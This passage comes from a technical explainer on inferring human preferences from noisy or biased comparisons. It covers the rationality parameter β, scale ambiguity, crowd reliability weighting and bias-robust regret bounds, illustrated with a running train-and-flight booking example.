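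With a fixed catalogue, the system does not need the features. It can keep the winner of each comparison and replace the loser until it has tried every option. For the four trips, it might show the flight with the coach, then the winner with the sleeper, then the sleeper with the day train. The average regrets for these comparisons are 0.28, 0.18 and 0.04. After that, the system shows the day train in both slots, and total regret stays at 0.50.

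The number of features, d, matters again when the options keep changing. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, considers a system that sees a new set of options each round, recommends one, and then learns which one the person considers best. If θ and each option's feature vector have length at most 1, the expected regret stays below a constant times √d, however many rounds there are. Earlier bounds for T rounds grew like √T or d log T, or were exponential in d, until two methods from 2026 reached order d.

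A simple example shows why √d regret is unavoidable. Suppose each of the d weights is either +1/√d or −1/√d, and each of the first d rounds offers two options that differ only in the sign of one feature, with a different feature each round. The system has to guess, so it is wrong half the time and loses 2/√d with each mistake. Its expected loss over the d rounds is √d. Sakaue proves a lower bound of exactly this size using sets of two options, where the person's answer is an ordinary comparison.

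The upper bound is of theoretical interest for now, because its constant is 2²¹ and nobody has found a way to run the method in a reasonable time. With 10 features, the bound on regret is 6.6 million units of utility. One of the other 2026 methods has a bound of order d and needs only one search through the options and about d² arithmetic operations per round. The setting is also easier for the learner than a duel. The person names the best option in the whole set, which can give as much information as many comparisons, and regret counts one recommendation instead of the two options shown.

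A rough calculation suggests what an ideal system could achieve between this limit and the noisy case. Questions that split the remaining candidates get reliable answers as long as the gaps still in doubt are wider than about 1/β. Reaching that point by halving takes about log₂(2β) answers per feature, or 43 answers for 10 features at β = 10. After that, the person starts to err on the questions that matter, and further learning follows the statistical rate of d√T/β. This sketch assumes that the catalogue contains the right pairs and that the system can recover from an early wrong answer, which would permanently exclude the true θ under pure cutting. If the calculation is roughly right, the initial loss should grow logarithmically in β, whereas the current bounds grow exponentially.

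### Low, middle and high rationality

The table compares the results for 10 features and utilities between −1 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The multipliers apply to d√T.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the person picks an option that is better by 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 99.3% |
| κ | 4.0 | 9.5 | 490 million |
| Multiplier in the older bounds, κ/β | 40 | 9.5 | 49 million |
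| Multiplier proved for SI-CDB | 10 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Multiplier if regret falls like 1/β | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rounds until d√T/β is below one unit per round | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Initial term in GINOP's bound, κd³/β | 40,000 | 9,500 | 49 billion |
| Main difficulty in practice | Nearly every answer is a coin flip | Answers are noisy but useful | Wide gaps reveal only the order, so the system must find near-ties |

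## What if the person's rationality is unknown or varies?

The results so far assume that the designer knows β, or at least an upper limit on it. But the assistant doesn't initially know how consistent each traveller is, and the same traveller may choose carefully on a Sunday evening and carelessly in a taxi. Asking more questions of the usual kind doesn't help, because the answers contain no information about β on its own.

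### Answers reveal only the product βθ

Take any positive number c, and compare a traveller who has rationality β and preference vector θ with one who has rationality β/c and preference vector cθ. The second traveller picks the first option with probability

σ((β/c)(cθ)·z) = σ(βθ·z),

the same as the first traveller. This holds for every question, so the two travellers give any series of answers with equal probability. Choosing questions adaptively makes no difference, because the assistant bases each choice on earlier answers, which have the same distribution for both. Doubling β and halving θ therefore changes nothing that the assistant can observe. It can learn the vector w = βθ as precisely as it likes, but not how w divides into β and θ. A Bayesian assistant with a prior over both will still produce a posterior for β, but once it knows w, the split comes entirely from the prior.

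Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, find the same ambiguity in competitive games, where an observer can't tell a very rational player with little at stake from an erratic player with a lot at stake. They resolve it by assuming a length for θ. If the assumed length is twice the true one, the estimate of β is half what it should be, but the estimated direction of θ is still correct. In their simulations, the error in the direction stayed low for assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it.

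For one person and one kind of question, the direction of w is usually enough. An assistant that has learned w = (4, 3) will recommend the day train no matter how w divides into β and θ. It can also work out how much cheapness makes up for a given loss of comfort, because the ratio of two weights doesn't depend on β.

The scale matters when the assistant compares utility with something outside the questions. Suppose it could pay a fee to hold a seat on the day train. The day train beats the sleeper by 0.40 in units of w, which is a utility gap of 0.08 if β is 5 and 0.40 if β is 1. The assistant therefore can't tell whether the fee is worth paying. If the questions had included prices in euros as a feature, it could have used the weight on euros to compare the gap with the fee.

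Combining people is harder. Let the traveller with β = 5 share a trip with a companion who cares only about comfort, θ = (1, 0), and answers with β = 1. The sum of their utilities is 1.80 for the sleeper and 1.68 for the day train. But an assistant that assumes β = 1 for both adds up their w vectors instead, and gets 5.4 for the sleeper and 5.6 for the day train. It picks the day train because the first traveller answers more consistently, which is a poor reason to give someone's wishes five times the weight. (Giving everyone a θ of length 1 is itself a convention for comparing people, and choice data can't justify it.)

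A similar problem arises when one person gives several kinds of feedback, such as careful comparisons and hurried bookings. Both reflect the same θ, so an assistant can estimate the ratio of their β values from the data. An assistant that assumes a single β will give too much weight to the hurried bookings.

### Calibrating β on a known utility function

One way to measure β is to ask people to choose according to a utility function that the system already knows. This is the procedure in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues. The trip assistant might ask the traveller to choose on behalf of a client for whom comfort counts 0.8 and cheapness 0.6. It then knows the gap gᵢ in every question, and the maximum likelihood estimate of β solves

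Σ (yᵢ − σ(βgᵢ)) gᵢ = 0.

If every question has the same gap g and the traveller gets a fraction p of them right, the solution is β̂ = log(p/(1 − p))/g. For example, if the gap is 0.20 and the traveller picks the sleeper over the coach 73% of the time, the estimated β is about 5.

The estimate of β is rough when there are few answers. One answer gives information g²σ′(βg) about β, which is never more than 0.44/β². The standard error after n answers is therefore at least about 1.5β/√n. After 20 answers, that is 34% of β, and reducing it to 10% takes at least about 230 answers.

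Calibration also assumes that people err as often when applying someone else's stated weights as when consulting their own tastes. They could err more or less often, since applying weights is arithmetic and consulting tastes is introspection. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that getting someone to adopt a given reward function may be difficult outside the laboratory. They suggest instead fitting β while averaging over the unknown rewards, but this again relies on a prior for their scale.

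### Why a high guess does more harm than a low one

The system assumes a value β̂ for β. A wrong β̂ does harm when a prior or a constraint fixes the length of θ, because the fit then can't adjust that length to compensate. This is the case in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues, where every reward vector has length 1.

Suppose the person mistakenly picks an option that is worse by g. Under the true θ, this choice has probability σ(−β̂g), which is less than e^(−β̂g), so the likelihood of the true θ falls exponentially as β̂ rises. A correct choice can't make up for this, because its probability is at most 1, only twice that of a coin flip.

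The four candidate vectors from the Bayesian example show the size of the effect. Each vector starts with a probability of 25%, and the traveller mistakenly chooses the coach over the sleeper in the first answer. The probability of the true θ then falls to 23% if the assistant assumes β̂ = 1, to 15% if it assumes the correct value of 5, and to 0.4% if it assumes 25.

Over many answers to this question, the true θ has an average log loss of 0.58 when β̂ is correct. The loss rises to 0.65 when β̂ is five times too low and to 1.35 when it is five times too high. The loss of 1.35 is almost twice the 0.69 that results from giving each option a probability of 0.5.

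Ghosal and colleagues also relate β̂ to confidence, which they measure by the entropy of the posterior. At β̂ = 0, the posterior equals the prior because choices don't count as evidence. As β̂ goes to infinity, a single choice rules out every reward function under which a different choice would have been better. A system with a high β̂ therefore becomes confident quickly, even when the person chose by mistake.

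### The simulations and the user study

The experiments use a 10-by-10 grid with tiles in four colours, and the system has to learn the reward for each colour. It receives demonstrations, in which the person steers a marker to the goal, comparisons between two routes, or "e-stops", in which the person decides where along a planned route a robot should halt. The simulated person first gives five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, for calibration, and then five on an unknown one. The route the system would then choose is scored on a scale where 0 is the best possible and 1 is no better than a random policy.

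When the simulated person was very noisy, fitting β gave much lower regret than the common default of β̂ = 1, and nearly matched using the true β. The default did about as well as the fitted value when the person was more rational than the default implied.

Fitting β still reduced regret for some simulated people with systematic biases, namely those who are short-sighted and those who fixate on the most intense moment of a route. With both biases at once, regret was 0.37 under the default, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for a system with an exact model of the biases. Fitting didn't help with people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Their best-fitting β changed from one reward function to the next, so a value from calibration didn't carry over to other reward functions.

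The user study had seven participants aged 21 to 58. For each of five reward functions, shown on screen, each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons. The demonstrations were deliberately difficult, with a marker that moved six times a second and kept sliding if nobody pressed a key. For the comparisons, participants had unlimited time and saw a count of how long each route spent on each colour.

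The researchers fitted β on four reward functions and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. Compared with the default, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where participants made almost no errors. Fitting β helped most clearly when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001).

These p-values are probably too small, because five trials from one person are not independent. Also, the study is about slips in carrying out stated goals, so it provides little evidence about people who are unsure of their own tastes.

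### When a low guess fails

Ghosal and colleagues recommend using a low estimate of β when its value is uncertain. They support this with a proof that if the person never errs, the true reward function is a maximum likelihood estimate whatever β̂ the system assumes. The proof omits the denominator of the choice probability, and the claim is false in general.

The trips provide a counterexample. Suppose a traveller with θ = (0.8, 0.6) never errs and answers each of the five questions that have a better option the same number of times. An assistant that restricts θ to length 1 and assumes β̂ = 0.1 estimates θ̂ = (0.92, 0.39). This ranks the sleeper above the day train, although the traveller chose the day train over the sleeper every time. At this β̂ the curve σ is almost straight, so the fit maximises the total utility gap in favour of the chosen options, and questions with large feature differences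 have the most influence on the estimate. At β̂ = 1 the estimate is (0.87, 0.48), which ranks the day train above the sleeper again. The advice is therefore sound for moderate underestimates but not for extreme ones.

A low guess for β can also lead the system to ask for the wrong kind of feedback. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for e-stops and 10 for comparisons, so a system using the default of 1 greatly underestimated how useful comparisons were. Using the correct values to choose which feedback to ask for made a large difference. When the system instead assumed β̂ = 10 for a person whose true values were 1 or lower, using the correct values to interpret the feedback mattered more than using them to choose it.

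Even when β is the same for every kind of feedback, its value affects which kind the system should request. Demonstrations gave the most information when the person was very rational, but comparisons gave more when the person was erratic. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among all possible routes, most of which reveal little about the reward, and an erratic person often picks one of those. A comparison can leave such routes out.

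Confidence sets call for the opposite caution: since they need an upper limit on β, the designer has to guess high there.

### Different people, different β

Companies that collect comparisons from crowds usually assume that all workers share one set of utilities and differ only in reliability. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each worker s a value βₛ between −1 and 1 and estimate these values together with the utilities. A βₛ of 0 describes someone who clicks at random, and a negative βₛ someone who tends to pick the worse option. Because the likelihood contains the products of βₛ and the utilities, the fit is no longer convex, and the method alternates between simpler problems:

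1. Compute a weight κᵢ for each answer from the current estimates. It is ¼ when the answer was a toss-up and smaller when one option was a clear favourite.
2. Hold the utilities fixed and set βₛ = Σdᵢ / (2Σκᵢdᵢ²) for each worker, where dᵢ is the utility gap in favour of the option the worker picked.
3. Hold every βₛ fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the utilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle, then return to step 1.

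For a worker who clicks at random, positive and negative utility gaps cancel, so the estimated βₛ is near 0. The scale ambiguity affects all workers together, so the method rescales the utilities to a standard size and adjusts every βₛ to match. The ratios between workers' βₛ values remain meaningful.

On real data the gains were small. In a set of 250,249 judgements about which of two faces is older, the method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry fit. The dataset's organisers had already used test questions to remove poor workers. On 11,763 judgements of reading difficulty, the method scored 69.59%, compared with 68.04% for the plain fit and 70.02% for an older method, Crowd-BT. That dataset has only about 19 answers per worker, too few to measure anyone's β well. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the face data, up to 44%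 of all workers, the plain fit deteriorated sharply, while the methods that estimate reliability declined much less.

Estimating reliability across people is risky in matters of taste unless the model also lets θ vary from person to person. A worker who disagrees with the majority about a face's age is probably wrong, because faces have true ages, but a traveller who disagrees about trips may simply want something different. Suppose the crowd's shared estimate is θ = (0.8, 0.6), and a traveller with β = 5 cares only about price. If this traveller answers the six trip questions many times, the shared model fits their answers best with a β of about 0.8. This is roughly a sixth of the true value, so their answers would have little influence on the shared estimate.

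### When someone's answers point the wrong way

A negative β is worth detecting because a person who reliably picks the worse option is as informative as one who reliably picks the better. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert a signed trust value α in place of β and learn it along with a neural network's reward function. They prove what the answers can determine. If two sets of parameters predict the same answers, then for every pair that expert k has judged,

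αₖ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) = α′ₖ(R′ᵢ − R′ⱼ).

Each expert's reward differences can therefore change only by a common factor. Two experts who have judged the same pair must share the same factor, unless the options are tied. If such overlaps link all the experts, and the comparisons link all the options, one factor applies to everyone.

That factor may be negative. Flipping the sign of the reward function and of every trust value leaves all predictions unchanged, so the data can't distinguish three reliable experts and one adversary from three adversaries and one reliable expert. Hosseini and colleagues rely on most experts being reliable. They start with all rewards equal and the same trust in everyone, so that the first update works like a vote. In simulations with three reliable experts and one adversary, this starting point led to the correct sign in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs from a large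 random starting point. With one reliable expert and three adversaries, it failed every time.

In a simulated robot task where one of four experts always favoured the worse clip, the method reached a success rate of about 85%. The best competing method reached about half that, and ordinary training with equal weights stayed near zero. All the experts were simulated, and the theorem doesn't apply to the robot tasks because no two experts judged the same pair. With linear utility, experts don't need to judge the same pairs, because each expert's own answers can determine αₖθ if the questions they answer cover every direction.

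A system that serves one person has no majority to compare that person with, so it has to assume that β is positive. This seems safe unless the person has misread the buttons.

### A different β for each answer

Consistency can also change from one answer to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower β for answers that look like the product of a known fallacy. A language model acting as judge reads the question, both responses and the person's pick, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the pick. The answer then gets

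β = σ(k(t − D)),

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply β drops around it. The pull of an answer on the fit is proportional to β, so a suspicious pick barely counts.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions that tend to provoke fallacies, one of 205 and the other of about 29,000. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They constructed the picks themselves, without human annotators, so that the biased answer won three times out of four. They then fitted a reward model to the picks and trained a language model against it.

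| Larger dataset | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every answer | 1.8% |
| Trained with β adjusted for each answer | 67.6% |

Other constant values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) did no better than 1, as expected from the scale ambiguity, since a constant β only rescales the learned utilities. On the smaller dataset, the adjusted method scored 49.2%, against 9 to 10% for the constant values. It also scored 8.3 points above the untrained model, but that difference was not statistically significant with only 21 test questions.

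Most of the correction comes from the judge. Relative to training with β = 1, accuracy rose by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types where its recognition was close to chance.

Because β depends on which option the person picked, the formula can favour one option as well as discounting noise. Suppose people choose two answers equally often, and the judge assigns β = 0.9 to picks of the first and 0.1 to picks of the second. The best fit then puts the first answer ahead by about 3 units, which at β = 1 means a 95% chance of choosing it, although the people were indifferent. The designer may want this on a question of logic, but on the choice between the sleeper and the coach it would replace the traveller's taste with the judge's.

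Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and limit the method to well-documented fallacies. Making β depend only on the question would leave the tie intact, but they argue it would also discount people who answer a tricky question correctly.

### Fixing the scale with thresholds, money or time

None of these methods recovers the absolute scale of utility, which requires a reference point outside the comparisons. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, use two thresholds. In their model, which has Thurstone's normal errors, each response has a mean utility r and its own spread s, and multiplying all the means and spreads by the same number changes no choice probability. They therefore add two yes-or-no labels per response, for whether its utility exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the proportions of "yes"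 are q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and r = τ₁ + s Φ⁻¹(q₁).

Suppose "acceptable" means a utility of at least 0 and "excellent" means at least 1. If a traveller calls the sleeper acceptable on 90% of occasions and excellent on 30%, its mean utility is 0.71 and its spread is 0.55. Two travellers' utilities are then comparable, as long as both mean the same thing by "excellent".

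Fang and colleagues took their labels from existing reward models and language-model judges. After training on one preference dataset, their model ranked 78% to 82% of pairs correctly on a standard benchmark, depending on the source of the labels. The same model without the labels ranked 73% correctly, and Bradley–Terry ranked 72%. The labels probably helped by adding information about quality. Fixing the scale can't explain the gain, because rescaling never changes which response ranks higher.

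Money is the natural reference point when the system has to pay people. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) consider a grid operator that asks households to shift their electricity use. The operator learns the households' costs from comparisons and pays each household what its flexibility saves the others, so households have little to gain from answering dishonestly.

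The main results assume that β is known. When it is unknown, the operator first learns the product βθ from ordinary comparisons. It then asks the household to choose between two offers with the same schedule but payments that differ by Δp. The household picks the higher payment with probability σ(βΔp), so the operator can estimate β from these choices and divide βθ by the estimate β̂ to get the costs θ in units of money. Any error in β̂ affects every cost estimate. For example, if β̂ is 25% too high, all the estimated costs are 20% too low, however many ordinary comparisons the operator has made.

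Offering the same schedule twice with different payments simplifies the analysis but probably overstates β, because the household only has to pick the larger payment. If it takes the extra euro 99% of the time, the operator infers a β of 4.6 per euro. If its β is really 2 when it weighs money against a cold house, the operator will estimate the household's costs at less than half their true value. Landolt and colleagues note that any pair of schedules would work in principle. Pairs with a real trade-off seem safer.

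The assistant could use response times to tell patience from strength of preference. In the glancing procedure described earlier, a traveller who favours the sleeper on 55% of glances and waits for a lead of five chooses it 73% of the time. So does a traveller who favours it on 73% of glances and decides after one glance. Choices alone can't distinguish the two, but the first traveller needs about 23 glances on average. The assistant could therefore recognise a faint preference that someone has considered at length, and could notice when a person starts to hurry. Distractions would mislead the assistant, as they would with the earlier method based on response times.

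## What if the person's errors are not random noise?

A traveller who follows the Boltzmann model is more likely to choose the better trip on every question, as long as β is above zero, so enough answers will reveal any preference. Other errors make the traveller more likely to choose the worse trip every time the same question comes up.

Suppose the sleeper's listing has a flattering photograph, and the traveller overrates that trip by 0.16 whenever they see it. At β = 5 they would otherwise pick the day train over the sleeper 60% of the time. The photograph turns the perceived gap from 0.08 into −0.08, so they pick the day train only 40% of the time. The table shows how often the majority of their answers favours the wrong trip:

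| Answers | Random noise only | Noise and photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,001 | Almost never | Almost always |

Random errors tend to cancel because they are independent, but the photograph pushes every answer in the same direction. After n answers, the mean squared error in the day train's share of the picks is about 0.24/n + 0.20², where the first term is noise and the second is a bias that more answers don't reduce. The two terms are equal after six answers, and from then on most of the error is bias. As answers accumulate, the confidence set shrinks around the wrong value, and the assistant becomes more certain of it.

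A bias of this kind can't be detected from the person's answers. Someone whose true weight on comfort is 0.8 but who overrates it by 0.2 per unit chooses exactly like someone whose true weight is 1.0. Any guarantee of learning the true preferences therefore needs an assumption that limits the bias, and the models below differ mainly in that assumption.

### A budget for the total bias

Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, let an arbitrary error c distort each utility gap before the person chooses. With utility scaled so that β = 1, the person picks the first option with probability

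σ(utility gap + c).

The error c in each round can depend on the options shown and on everything that happened earlier. The only limit is on its total size over T rounds, C = Σ|c|. Earlier work on corrupted duels mostly counted flipped answers instead. That suits fake clicks better than honest misperception, because a flip reverses an answer completely, while a small c only slightly changes the probability of each answer.

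Cheng and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret below the order of d·max(√T, C), where d is the number of features. The √T term comes from random noise. A simplified version of the argument shows where the C term comes from. Suppose the day train is better than the sleeper by 0.08, but in each of 1,000 questions a bias of the same size cancels the difference, so the traveller picks each trip half the time. The total bias, in the traveller's utility units, is 80. The traveller would choose the same way if the sleeper were better by 0.08 and the opposite bias hid it. The assistant can't tell these two situations apart, so in at least one of them it fills at least half of its slots with the worse trip and loses at least 40.

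Cheng and colleagues also study people who improve with practice, whose errors in round t are no larger than a constant times t^(ρ−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. These errors add up to at most order T^ρ. The lower bound remains d·max(√T, T^ρ), even if the system knows ρ. This is because the limit on the error is tightest in the last round, at about T^(ρ−1), so a bias of that size in every round stays within the limit and still adds up to about T^ρ.

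When ρ is known, the RoSMID algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It requires utility to be strongly concave, which means the utility curve bends downwards everywhere, as when each extra degree of comfort is worth less than the last. It also requires options that vary continuously, so it suits choosing a seat width better than choosing from a list of four trips.

When the amount of bias is unknown, the designer has to choose how much protection to build in. Cheng and colleagues analyse dueling bandit gradient descent, a method from Yue and Joachims that shows the current best guess beside a nearby option in a random direction, and moves towards that option if the person prefers it. Putting the two options further apart makes the person's true preference between them stand out more against a given bias, but adds regret even when there is no bias. The designer sets the distance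 in proportion to T^(−α), with α at most ¼, and regret is then at most of order √d (T^(1−α) + T^α C). For a million rounds, leaving out √d and constants, the bound is about 32,000 + 32C with α = ¼ and 178,000 + 5.6C with α = ⅛. The larger distance, α = ⅛, has the better guarantee once C exceeds about 5,600.

### More people, same bias

One possible remedy is to ask several people. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much this helps. In each of K rounds, the system produces a clip of behaviour, and M sources, which might be annotators, experts or automated judges, compare it with a clip from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the new clip may differ from an ideal judge's, by a total of at most ω over all K rounds.

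If the system knows how its actions affect the world, Shi and colleagues' algorithm has regret of order √(K/M) + ω, leaving out logarithms and the number of features. They prove that no method can do better than the larger of the two terms. More sources reduce the first term because their random errors are independent, but may not reduce the second because the sources may all be wrong in the same direction. Twenty-five travellers who see the same photograph will on average overrate the sleeper as much as one does. If half of them saw a flattering photograph and half an ugly one, averaging would remove much of the bias, but a worst-case guarantee must also hold when the biases don't cancel.

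The table gives the size of these terms for 10,000 rounds. The last column is for a standard method that pools all the answers and allows only for random noise. It gives a lower bound on that method's regret in an example that Shi and colleagues construct.

| ω | Average shift per answer | 1 source | 25 sources | Pooling without allowing for bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 points | 110 | 30 | 1,000 |
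| 100 | 1 point | 200 | 120 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 1,100 | 1,020 | 10,000 |

Regret can't exceed 10,000, so the pooling method can fail completely when the average answer is off by a single percentage point. Its confidence set is too narrow to contain the person's true preferences, and because the method favours options that might be excellent, it keeps choosing those that the bias makes look better than they are.

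The algorithm of Shi and colleagues avoids this by giving less weight to some answers when it fits the utilities. It reduces an answer's weight if the utility functions still under consideration disagreed about that question much more than about earlier ones, since a biased answer there would move the estimate furthest. The weight depends on the question and not on which option the source picked, whereas the fallacy-detecting judge in the previous section discounted particular picks.

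The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω, and its guarantee fails if the true value is higher. Shi and colleagues suggest setting the limit at √(K/M), the point at which bias starts to outweigh noise. The total bias must also grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The photograph breaks this condition because it shifts every answer by 20 percentage points, which makes ω 0.2K. No algorithm can then guarantee that the average loss will shrink towards zero.

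The model also treats every departure from the ideal judge as an error. In matters of taste, a departure may reflect a real difference in preference, as with the traveller who wants something different from most people.

### People who are still finding out what they like

Some biases fade because the person learns. A traveller who has never taken a sleeper train may avoid them because of a mistaken belief about the noise, and will keep avoiding them until that belief changes. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* that such errors differ from random noise because they depend on what the person has already tried. The system's past suggestions can therefore cause them.

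In their model, the person doesn't know θ and chooses using a current estimate θₜ. Let V sum xxᵀ over the options the person has taken so far, including any taken before meeting the system. A person is (c, γ)-rational if, with high probability, two conditions hold at every round t:

1. The estimate satisfies ‖θₜ − θ‖_V ≤ c·t^γ, up to a factor that depends on the required probability.
2. The person picks the option with the larger θₜ·x + b‖x‖_V⁻¹, where b can be any number between −c·t^γ and c·t^γ.

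The quantity ‖x‖_V⁻¹ measures how much an option differs from the person's past choices. The value of b is positive when the person is curious about unfamiliar options and negative when they are wary of them, and it can change from round to round. A person who learned by ordinary least squares would satisfy the first condition for any γ above zero. Larger values of γ describe slower learning or stronger exploration. At γ = ½, the person may never get close to the truth.

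If a traveller has made 100 trips by day train and none by sleeper, and V starts from the identity matrix, their estimate of the day train's utility can be wrong by up to 0.10 times the bound in the first condition, and their estimate of the sleeper's by up to 0.43 times. If they had split the trips evenly, both figures would be 0.14. So the assistant can make the traveller's answers more reliable by giving them experience of the sleeper.

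The algorithm, called RAES, does this deliberately. It keeps an ellipsoid of possible preference vectors and sorts the rounds into three kinds:

- In a cutting round, it shows two options whose feature difference lies along one of the ellipsoid's long directions. It then discards most of the vectors that the answer contradicts, keeping a margin for the person's possible error.
- If that margin would be too wide for the cut to be useful, it shows a pair chosen to give the person experience of whatever they know least about. It ignores the answer.
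- After a preset number of rounds, it shows its best guess in both slots.

The first step builds on a method for someone who knows θ exactly and never errs. For such a person, the error in the estimated direction of θ after T answers is at most 2√(d−1)·exp(2/d − T/(2d²)), where d is the number of features. With 10 features, about 1,320 answers bring the error down to 0.01, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 460 more.

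For a person who is still learning, Yao and colleagues prove a regret bound of order c·d²·T^(1/2+γ), omitting logarithms. With c = 1, 10 features, and other constants ignored, the bound falls below one unit per round after 10,000 rounds if γ is close to 0, but only after 100 million if γ is ¼. The theorem also assumes a densely filled catalogue with a smoothly curved boundary, and a catalogue of four trips doesn't meet that assumption.

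The power of T in the regret bound can't be improved. If the person's experience is varied, the error in a perceived gap falls like t^(γ−1/2), so the total bias is of order T^(1/2+γ). This is the decaying error of Cheng and colleagues with ρ = ½ + γ. They extend their lower bound to linear utility and conclude that the result of Yao and colleagues is tight in T. The lower bound contains d where the upper bound has d², so how the regret must depend on the number of features, d, is still open.

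### What a learner's choices leave hidden

RAES can choose its questions. In May 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues published results for a system that tries to infer the rewards behind a learner's choices only by observing which option the learner takes each time.

If the system knows only that the learner's average regret tends to zero, it can learn which option is best and nothing else. To identify the best option, it can predict whatever the learner chose last time. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total loss then exceeds the learner's by at most one unit. It can't learn more because different rewards can produce the same choices. A learner who always takes the first option has no regret if only that option is worth anything, and also none if all the options are equally good. Whatever rewards the system infers will be wrong by a constant amount per round in at least one of these cases.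 The learner's choices also don't show what to offer if the first option becomes unavailable.

The result is different for a learner whose choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern. If β is known, the system can infer utility gaps from how often the learner takes each option. At β = 5, a traveller choosing freely among the four trips will eventually take the day train 46% of the time and the sleeper 31%. The gap between them is then log(46/31)/5 = 0.08, which is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the total error of these estimates over T rounds grows like √T if the learner's own error grows no faster than √T. The constant is larger when the learner takes the least popular option more rarely, so it grows quickly as β rises.

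A system that only observes therefore learns most from people who keep making mistakes. A system that can choose which options to offer can also learn by leaving out the day train and seeing what the traveller takes instead.

### Differences too small to notice

The next model, from *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), has no random errors. A person names the better option whenever the utility gap exceeds a threshold ε, and otherwise answers "indistinguishable". Repeating a question is pointless because the answer will be the same.

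That creates a difficulty. With a Boltzmann chooser, the frequency of errors shows how large a gap is, but a threshold chooser who prefers the sleeper to the coach reveals only that the gap is more than ε. Shao and colleagues measure its size by weakening the better option until the person can no longer tell the two apart. They do so by mixing it with "do nothing", an alternative worth zero. The procedure for k features is as follows:

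1. Find the best option for each feature taken alone, and ask the person to compare them. The winner becomes the benchmark.
2. Add further options one at a time, each with a large component in a direction that the earlier ones don't cover. Shao and colleagues call the resulting set a basis.
3. For each of the others, use binary search to find the ratio of its utility to the benchmark's. If the option is worth less, for example, compare it with a chance r of getting the benchmark and otherwise nothing, and adjust r until the person answers "indistinguishable".
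4. Solve the resulting linear equations for θ, up to its length.

Suppose ε = 0.05 for the trips. The sleeper is the most comfortable and the coach is the cheapest. The traveller prefers the sleeper, so it becomes the benchmark, and the coach completes the basis. The assistant then offers the coach against a 50% chance of the sleeper, worth 0.45, and the traveller takes the coach. They can't tell the difference between the coach and a 75% chance of the sleeper, worth 0.675. So the coach is worth about three quarters as much as the sleeper, which gives a preference vector of (0.82, 0.57). After three answers, the estimate is close to the true (0.8, 0.6) and ranks the day train first.

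This search would often fail with a Boltzmann traveller. At β = 5, they would answer the question about the 50% chance wrongly 22% of the time, and the search for the ratio would then continue in the wrong half of the range.

The system asks on the order of k log(k/ε) questions, so a person who can notice differences half as large has to answer only about k more. Some loss remains however many questions the system asks, and Shao and colleagues bound it by a multiple of k^(13/6)·ε^(1/3). The cube root makes this guarantee weak, because the threshold ε has to shrink a thousandfold to reduce the bound tenfold. They don't know whether the cube root is necessary.

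The version of the method with this bound has a setting that depends on the threshold ε. The system can estimate ε by asking the person to compare the benchmark with a slightly weakened copy. The traveller in the example can't tell the sleeper from a 95% chance of the sleeper, a utility gap of 0.045, but notices the difference when the chance falls to 90%. This measures ε only relative to the sleeper's utility, so the scale of utility is as arbitrary as it was with β.

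The weakest assumption is probably the one behind mixing, that a person values a 75% chance of a trip at exactly three quarters of the value of the trip. People may not treat chances that way. For coffee, Shao and colleagues propose diluting the better blend with water, which avoids gambles but assumes that half-strength coffee is half as good as full-strength coffee.

### Proposing something better

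In all the models so far in which the system asks questions, it chooses both options. In coactive learning (Shivaswamy and Joachims, *Coactive Learning*, 2015), the system shows one option and the person responds with another that they like better. For example, a film service suggests a film, and the subscriber browses and rents a different one. The subscriber is boundedly rational and searches only part of the catalogue, so the rented film is usually better than the suggestion but not the best available.

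Shivaswamy and Joachims measure the quality of a reply by how much of the possible improvement it achieves. Let x be the option on show, x̄ the reply and x* the best option. Then

θ·(x̄ − x) = α θ·(x* − x) − ξ,

where α is between 0 and 1 and the slack ξ makes up any difference. If the assistant shows the coach and the traveller answers with the sleeper, they gain 0.20 of a possible 0.28, so the equation holds with α = 0.71 and no slack.

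The learning rule, the Preference Perceptron, is very simple. The system starts with a weight vector w of zero, shows the option with the highest w·x, and adds x̄ − x to w after each reply. The table follows a traveller who answers the coach and the flight with the sleeper, and the sleeper with the day train:

| Round | w | Shown | Reply |
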